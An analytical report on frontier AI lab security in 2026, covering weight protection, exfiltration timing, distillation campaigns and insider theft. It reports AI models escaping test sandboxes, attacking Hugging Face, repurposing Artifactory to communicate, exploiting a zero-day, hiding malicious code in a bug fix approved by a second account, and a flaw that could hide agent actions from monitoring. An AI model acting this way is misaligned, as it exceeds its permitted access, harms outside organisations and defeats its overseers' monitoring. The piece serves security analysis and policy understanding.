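Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who previously led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks they should have to do much more. To test this claim, outsiders would need to know how much the companies spend on security and compare that with their spending on compute.

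The companies accept part of the criticism. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers requires more investment, as well as cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security is a main priority and that it uses several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

On 2 December, the same week the ratings came out, the NSA said that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and stealing one of these discoveries might let them read them sooner. They might not need to steal the model's weights, since a mathematical method can fit in a short document.

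The ratings are better evidence that protection is inadequate than that it is falling further behind. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI systems improved rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies then seemed likely to make. Models have since improved rapidly, and two of the leading developers are reportedly at about SL3. But without earlier ratings made by the same method, it is impossible to tell whether the companies' security has improved or stayed the same.

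### Speed and security at OpenAI

OpenAI employees have described how a company can put speed ahead of security. Some raised concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

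OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working. OpenAI also answered the specific complaints.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo). Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models.

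This reply is more reassuring about weights than about algorithmic insights, because a company may not know which parts of its ordinary code would be most useful to a competitor. In July 2026, outside researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into employees' accounts and then reached the monorepo.

OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find important information there. OpenAI said it has since restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed this.

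Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of tools such as its *sandboxes*, the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made them less secure. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and pointed to its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024.

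In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He was concerned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, so that OpenAI's research would advance China's AI as well as its own. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, the breach was limited, but this also supports the employees' complaint, because details worth stealing were in channels that every employee could read.

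*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes separate warnings that two employees emailed to top executives. The employees thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

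OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models in most settings, including whenever its own staff use them with tools. It also says that the company should train frontier models without live internet access.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources who were unhappy with the company's security. But in its replies to Reuters, OpenAI mostly discussed what it has changed since and how sensitive the exposed material was. It did not contradict the main claim, that its security lagged behind its growth for several years.

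It is less clear that growth was the cause. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security firm Abundant Security, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown very quickly and focused on beating its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the attacks by OpenAI's models were in some sense specific to OpenAI, which he said had very bad security and careless training practices.

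Both explanations have some merit. Some employees were complaining before most of the investment arrived, so growth cannot be the whole cause. But Frenkel and colleagues note that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, so OpenAI's management cannot be the whole cause either. Investment made the weaknesses more serious, since OpenAI had much more to lose in 2026 than in 2022.

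### How protections slow research

AI companies got some of their openness from universities, where machine learning researchers discuss their work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve this culture because it attracts employees and helps ideas spread. Many of the stronger protections restrict that openness or make researchers wait.

| Protection | How it can slow research | Planned or adopted by |
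|---|---|---|
| Separating code and documents by project | Researchers cannot easily see how another team solved a problem | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Tools that let researchers use a model without direct access to its weights | An experiment that the tool does not support has to wait until someone extends it | Anthropic |
| Temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval | Work stops until someone reads and approves the request | Anthropic |
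| Allowing only approved software | Researchers have to wait before they can use a new program | Anthropic |
| Security reviews of internal tools | Researchers who modify a tool may have to wait for a review before using it | OpenAI |
| Training clusters with no internet connection | Staff have to bring in data and software by a controlled route, and models cannot practise on live websites | OpenAI |

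The delays add up because research on models proceeds by trial and error. A researcher might run and adjust an experiment four times in a day. If each adjustment needed an approval that took half a day, the same four attempts would take more than two days. The delays most affect exploratory work, where researchers do not know in advance which code, data or model they will need. A team that runs a finished model for customers makes fewer day-to-day changes and can probably work under strict rules more easily.

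Some protections have only minor drawbacks, and caps on outgoing traffic have almost none, according to some of RAND's experts. The harder conflicts between growth and protection arise at the higher security levels. Rosen's proposals to isolate systems and limit employees' access would change how most researchers work.

Competition makes a company reluctant to accept such delays. A developer that adds months of security work falls behind unless its rivals do the same. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a close race "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from hostile states. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Reuters noted that further layers of security could complicate those plans.

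Still, OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face. In August, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. It also introduced stricter requirements for training runs. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until the runs met those requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November, OpenAI had paused some internal training, held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged that the new requirements were slowing releases. In early November, it also announced another internal "security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*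 (2026).

OpenAI's executives had rejected delays in testing to keep releases on time, and the company later had to stop work to repair its security. Better monitoring might not have prevented the July attack, but skipping it saved less time than the executives probably expected. DePue's claim is also too strong as a general rule, because OpenAI gave up speed for security, though only after its models had attacked another company.

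## The view that growth pays for protection

People who think growth pays for protection expect investment to buy defences that a poorer company could not afford. OpenAI, for example, could move a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026 because it had a large engineering staff and enough money to delay other work. A small company making the same move might have had nobody left to run its product.

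### Why a larger company may be easier to protect

Much of the cost of security does not depend on how much a company sells. Once engineers have built a system for approving access to model weights, it can cover the next model too. If this kind of work cost $200 million a year, it would have been more than 4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

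Large sites have a similar advantage. A data centre needs guards, cameras and people watching its network at all hours whether it holds 1,000 chips or 100,000, so security costs less per chip as the site grows. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note in *CloakLM* that training takes place on a small number of tightly managed clusters, which lets the developer closely control where the weights are. This argument is much weaker for inference, which spreads copies of the weights across rented machines.

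Many of those machines belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were protecting other organisations' data long before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon runs separate clouds for the US government's secret and top-secret work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists a version of Claude that runs on them. Everyone who uses that version needs a security clearance and must work from an approved network. Large cloud companies can therefore provide very strict protection, but a developer could not impose those conditions on millions of ordinary customers.

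Owners also have a commercial reason to protect what they have paid for. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that it had reportedly distilled from OpenAI's. OpenAI then moved some of its technology to offline systems, introduced fingerprint scans at its offices and required approval for outside connections, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. This motive is weaker for harm that a thief might do to other people than for the company's own losses.

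### What each control stops

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls that protect its model weights, each blocking a different step in a theft. According to ai.rud.is, the August report contains the same ten. Several of the controls date back to Anthropic's first ASL-3 measures in May 2025.

A thief might begin by sending an engineer a link to a fake login page that captures any password typed there. A *hardware security key* is a small device for logging in that works only with the real site's address, so the fake page gets nothing the thief can use.

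The thief might instead trick the engineer into opening a malicious program. Anthropic's staff computers run only approved software, so they can block the program however it arrived. This protection is less useful if the thief finds a flaw in an approved program or tampers with one before Anthropic installs it.

Other controls make a stolen login less useful. Systems that hold weights accept logins only from devices that Anthropic manages and has approved, and they reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session lasts.

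An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop may pass all of these checks. *Network segmentation* then limits which systems they can reach. Anthropic separates systems by sensitivity, so breaking into a less sensitive one does not automatically give the intruder a path to the weights.

If the intruder requests access to the weights, a second employee must approve it. This protects against one stolen account or one dishonest employee. It does not help much if the second employee approves requests without reading them, or if the intruder controls both accounts.

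The intruder still has to get the weights out. Anthropic's cloud settings prevent anyone from saving them to storage outside the company's control, and limits on outgoing data slow a direct transfer. A central monitoring system collects records from across the network and flags unusual activity, ideally before the transfer finishes.

These controls are more useful together than separately, but outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic applies them. According to ai.rud.is, the August report has caveats on six of the ten, and Anthropic removed them from the public version.

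### How much time a data limit buys

A one-terabyte file is eight trillion bits, so sending it out takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about nine days at ten megabits per second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compression can shorten these times considerably.

A slower transfer helps defenders only if someone notices it. If defenders have the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief finishes a transfer of *T* days unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table shows this probability for a one-terabyte file, using two invented values of *p*.

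| Limit on outgoing data | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed if *p* is 5% | Chance of finishing unnoticed if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99.5% | 98% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 95% | 81% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 62% | 13% |

If monitoring is weak, the thief still succeeds more often than not, even under the strictest limit on connection speed. Good daily monitoring also makes little difference when connections are fast. A company therefore has to pay for both the limit and good monitoring, and apply the limit everywhere it keeps a copy of the weights.

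Limits on data transfer do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because a one-megabyte design document can be sent out in less than a second even at ten megabits per second.

### What companies did in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Critics say the same, but Anthropic's response supports the view that growth pays for protection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their training work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

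Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which is stricter than limiting the speed of that traffic. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired old systems that several teams had shared.

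Anthropic did not publish a budget for this work. If it had around 5,300 employees, the 150 engineers were about 3% of its staff. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year, three months of their time would cost just under $40 million, or about 0.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This estimate leaves out the permanent security team, new equipment and the cost of delaying products. But even if the true cost was ten times higher, Anthropic could easily have afforded it. This supports both the claim that growth can pay for protection and Neuberger's complaint that AI companies could spend much more on protection.

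OpenAI made its largest changes after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive overseeing product development, reassigned the production engineers, according to one source in a Reuters investigation that NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI also paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. It stopped many research projects involving its Astra model or cyber capabilities until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

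In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced a security sprint in November and hired the security firm Cathedral for it. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences.

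Investors are also funding companies that sell protection. AI security companies received more than a third of US cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the investment firm DataTribe reported by Help Net Security. Most of these start-ups are working on securing AI agents. But the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly for the second quarter in a row, while seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years. DataTribe thinks the fall may be ordinary variation. Still, there is little sign so far that the AI boom is increasing the number of new security companies.

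Spending more on protection does not help if a company overlooks the source of the problem. In its spring effort, Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside organisations. In July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during such tests, because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It has since added a program that watches for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person.

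### Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

AI models have become much better at the skills attackers need. In *capture-the-flag* challenges, participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). These are practice problems, and a real company would have defenders trying to stop the attack.

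In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had real internet access, according to ai.rud.is. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets without being told to. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both models had their cyber safeguards turned off.

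In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source program. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve its own change. It had picked the wrong target, but the attempt shows why two-person approval requires checking that the two accounts belong to different people. The institute's runs are evidence of what current models will attempt, but provide little evidence of how quickly their abilities are growing.

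OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the same abilities could make the internet more secure than it has ever been, but he adds in *The Defender's Window* that companies have to act now. His case is plausible because defenders can inspect their own code before an attacker sees it, and each flaw they fix is closed to every attacker. Frontier developers can also use their newest models before anyone outside the company. This head start may be short, since OpenAI itself estimates that openly available models are only a few months behind in cyber capability.

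Brockman tried this on his personal website, where an OpenAI product found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them, according to Help Net Security. Repairs take longer in a large company, where staff have to decide which reports matter, find out who is responsible for the affected system and test each fix. OpenAI has built what it calls a Defense Factory to speed this up. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the system investigates each report, merges duplicates and checks whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. It then finds an owner, gives reviewers a tested fix and checks again once the fix is in use.

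Finding a security flaw is only part of the work of protecting systems from it. While testing the company's defences, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code months earlier, in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. They released updated versions after the discovery, but the people who run the affected systems still have to install them.

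Some security weaknesses take years to fix. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which led to the NSA's warning in December. Fixing them requires switching to newer encryption based on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had planned to finish the switch several years from now but would aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The two companies can pay engineers to move faster, but many other organisations that use the same cryptography cannot afford to.

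AI also helps companies search far more activity than people could read. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Few other developers could afford a search on this scale, so it is some of the best evidence that wealth helps with security. But Anthropic did not discover one incident that happened in January until August.

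OpenAI also missed early signs of the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into a message board, and later used a zero-day vulnerability in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI admitted that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, safeguards on AI models blocked some of its work, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Investigators may need to examine malicious code, and a model may refuse to help because the request looks like an attacker's. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for every defender to have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Frontier developers can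 turn off the safeguards on their own models, but their suppliers usually cannot. AI may therefore protect the developers better than it protects the companies that hold copies of their weights.

Outsiders have confirmed only some of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

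The evidence does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. Frontier developers are probably among the defenders who gain most, because they have early access to strong models and enough engineers to act on the results. Companies that wait for others to release fixes are in a weaker position.

### Defences built for criminals

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the defences are meant to stop the wrong attackers. Anthropic's February report excludes states, sophisticated insiders, and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days.

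Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access more than by skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary researcher with no hacking experience could qualify. Two-person approval would hinder such a person, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop them.

A state can also defeat controls that work well against criminals. It can recruit both employees needed for an approval, tamper with a program on the approved list, or wait until an engineer has logged in with a hardware key and then take over the laptop. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to bypass the limit on outgoing data. No theft of a frontier developer's weights has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that the controls would stop a state, because a state would try hard to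 avoid being noticed. The security ratings reported in December suggest that the controls would not stop one.

Richer companies could pay for stronger protection, but some protections get more expensive as companies grow. Jain and colleagues report that confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, makes models respond about 10% to 20% more slowly. They say most inference runs without it for this reason, but they are proposing an alternative, which gives them some incentive to stress its drawbacks.

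If a 10% slowdown had meant that Anthropic needed 10% more hardware to serve its customers, the extra cost would have been about $240 million in the first half of 2026. This cost would rise with every machine the company added, unlike the cost of designing an approval system. Anthropic could afford it, but it would lose computing capacity when it already has too little to meet demand.

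## The view that capability leaks mainly through outputs, people and open models

Most of the defences described so far protect model weights. Some people doubt that weights are important enough to justify this much effort, because competitors have other ways to catch up. They can train their own models on the outputs of another company's model, hire or bribe people who know how that company works, or start from an open-weight model that is nearly as good. If most capability leaks in these ways, better security for weights will do little to slow competitors, whether or not growth pays for it.

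### How answers become training data

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the *teacher*) and saves the answers. After discarding the bad ones, it trains its own model (the *student*) to produce the same answers. The student predicts each token, a word or part of a word, of the teacher's answer, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more probable. If *x* is the question and *y₁*, *y₂* and so on are the tokens of the answer, training reduces this quantity:

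loss = −[log *p*(*y₁* | *x*) + log *p*(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) + …]

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to each token. If the teacher answers "Paris", a single token, and the student gives that token a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, acknowledged in an interview that the company has improved its models this way, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and that it expressly lets others distil R1.

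The most valuable output is often the model's reasoning, the text it writes before giving an answer. A student model can learn to imitate the steps in that reasoning, whereas the answer alone teaches it little about how to solve a hard problem. For this reason, Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. A teacher model can also help by writing tasks, cleaning data or grading the student's attempts.

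Distillation works best for the skills that the questions exercise, but it can improve other skills too. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic stated this finding without giving the measurements behind it.

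Anthropic points out that the student does not acquire the teacher's safeguards, so it may help with requests that the teacher would refuse. The student also remains limited by its own size and earlier training. For example, a weak student can learn to write in the style of a proof without being able to tell whether the proof is correct. The copier also does not learn from the teacher's answers how the developer trained the teacher.

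Distillation also reduces the need for compute without removing it. In July 2026, the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using similar hardware in Thailand (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot would have had less reason to seek out this hardware if the model's answers had been enough.

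Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in a July statement published by the company. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. He also supports strict limits on chip exports to China, and his estimate fits that policy because it implies that chips still decide who leads.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

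In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

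The September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company and its models | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the text to train three versions of Qwen |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
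| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean reasoning it had already extracted |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | No period | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |
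| MiniMax | No figure | No period | Ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges partly overlap in time with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. The periods in the table also differ in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with Moonshot's 250,000. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day and reached nearly 3 million on its busiest day.

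While trying to copy Claude, Moonshot and DeepSeek gave Anthropic, an American company, some of their customers' secrets. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed Claude's replies to the customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing working passwords for a Russian government database.

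Moonshot declined to comment on the report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment that Bloomberg sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* about the June accusation when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too.

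China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for claims of industrial-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to its own scientific strength, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

Two days before Anthropic published its report, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list, which leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the activity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, and some of the agencies' evidence may come from Anthropic, so their accusation is weaker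 confirmation of its report than it seems.

It seems likely that large-scale copying took place, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Testing that claim would require training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results.

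### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop Kimi K3. The three agencies repeated the claim in September, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

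Some of the public evidence suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. The evidence does not show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot obtained it, and some of the text could have come from public websites where people had posted Claude's answers.

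Other researchers were unconvinced, pointing to the lack of evidence, and some emphasised K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Experts also doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, since Anthropic had released it only shortly before, as Hamit notes.

Anthropic's September report supports the claim that K3 learned from Claude in general better than the claim that it learned mainly from Fable. Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older and less capable family of models than Fable. The attempt on Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

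### Why selling access makes copying hard to stop

A developer cannot keep a model's answers secret while selling them. Its best hope is to identify the buyers who use those answers to copy the model, but these buyers try to look like ordinary customers.

They usually buy access through intermediaries that American officials call *transfer stations*. These businesses open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Moonshot spread its 300,000 forwarded requests over 5,380 accounts, which comes to fewer than six requests per account per day, less than many office workers send to a chatbot. Alibaba sent roughly 850 requests from each account on its busiest day, but a customer running automated coding tools might send as many.

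Banning accounts slows a campaign but may not end it. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the same accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, since several companies can use one intermediary. Anthropic therefore tries to find out which organisation is behind suspicious accounts, so that it can act against the whole campaign at once.

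Some of those who copy a model never contact its developer. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that pass users' questions to Claude and keep the replies. The users were real people asking genuine questions, so their requests would not have looked suspicious.

The agencies advised developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, to share information with each other, and to alter answers slightly when they suspect copying, to make them less useful for training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have exchanged information on copying attempts since April. If a developer alters answers for a paying customer it wrongly suspects, that customer gets a worse product and may never know why.

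Obstacles can still make copying harder. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's safeguards made the results poor. Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One developer's restrictions may therefore send copiers to a competitor, just as strong security at one cloud provider may send a thief to another.

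Governments could try to deter the copiers. In an April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A commentary in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, expressed doubt that the government's plan would frighten Chinese AI companies. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported supports that doubt, because it ran mostly after the memo.

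### Whether copying answers is theft

American officials describe large-scale, covert distillation as theft of intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions against companies that do it. Developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so a company that does so usually breaks the terms of service, though breaking a contract is not in itself theft.

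American trade secret law, the most relevant here, protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids obtaining this information by improper means, including bribery and misrepresentation, but explicitly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions.

A company that opens an account with an AI developer in its own name, pays its bills and trains its own model on the answers has probably broken its contract, but it can argue that it was only studying a product it had bought. A company that uses stolen cards and false identities is in a much worse position, because fraud is illegal whether or not distillation is. The developer's claim is also stronger if the copier tricks the model into revealing reasoning that the developer hides. It is uncertain how courts would apply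 the law to distillation, and the outcome may depend more on how the copier got access than on what it did with the text.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, takes roughly this position. According to 林, he told Axios in July that distillation is a valuable way to learn, but that companies should be liable if they break contracts or violate privacy. Kratsios also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses. The American and Chinese governments therefore agree that the technique is common and often proper, but disagree about whether Chinese companies used it covertly and on a large scale, and whether that would amount to theft.

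Like some Chinese companies, xAI has trained its models on a competitor's outputs. Elon Musk admitted in court that it had used OpenAI's, as OpenAI pointed out in an announcement covered by Engadget. Anthropic also faces lawsuits from music publishers, who say it copied song lyrics without permission to train Claude. Anthropic argues that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Its position is not necessarily inconsistent, since people can read published lyrics without using a false identity. But the fair use argument makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that training on other people's work without permission is wrong in general.

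For a developer deciding what to protect, whether Alibaba's conduct was legally theft matters less than its effect. Either way, controls on who can copy the weights file would not have prevented it.

### Why know-how is harder to confine than weights

A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that it cannot confine algorithmic insights this way, because they are spread across files, conversations and people's memories. The study identified 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights, many of which involve no hacking. Participants thought recruiting or deceiving people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

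The study's main remedy is *compartmentalisation*. Each employee learns only what their work requires, so that fewer people and machines hold the complete method. The lower levels of protection are mostly routine security practice. At the two highest levels, a company would need rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. According to the study, these measures would probably interfere with daily work more than comparable protection for weights would.

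Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much a competitor could gain from leaked methods. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a competitor that learns everything a developer discovered in the past 16 months needs only a quarter of the compute that the older methods required. This assumes that the competitor had made none of those discoveries itself, when it would probably have made some. The rate of improvement may also have changed since 2023.

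The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in 2022. He copied text from Google's internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still employed by Google, he founded an AI company in China and presented it to investors in Beijing. He also let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work in the United States when he was in China.

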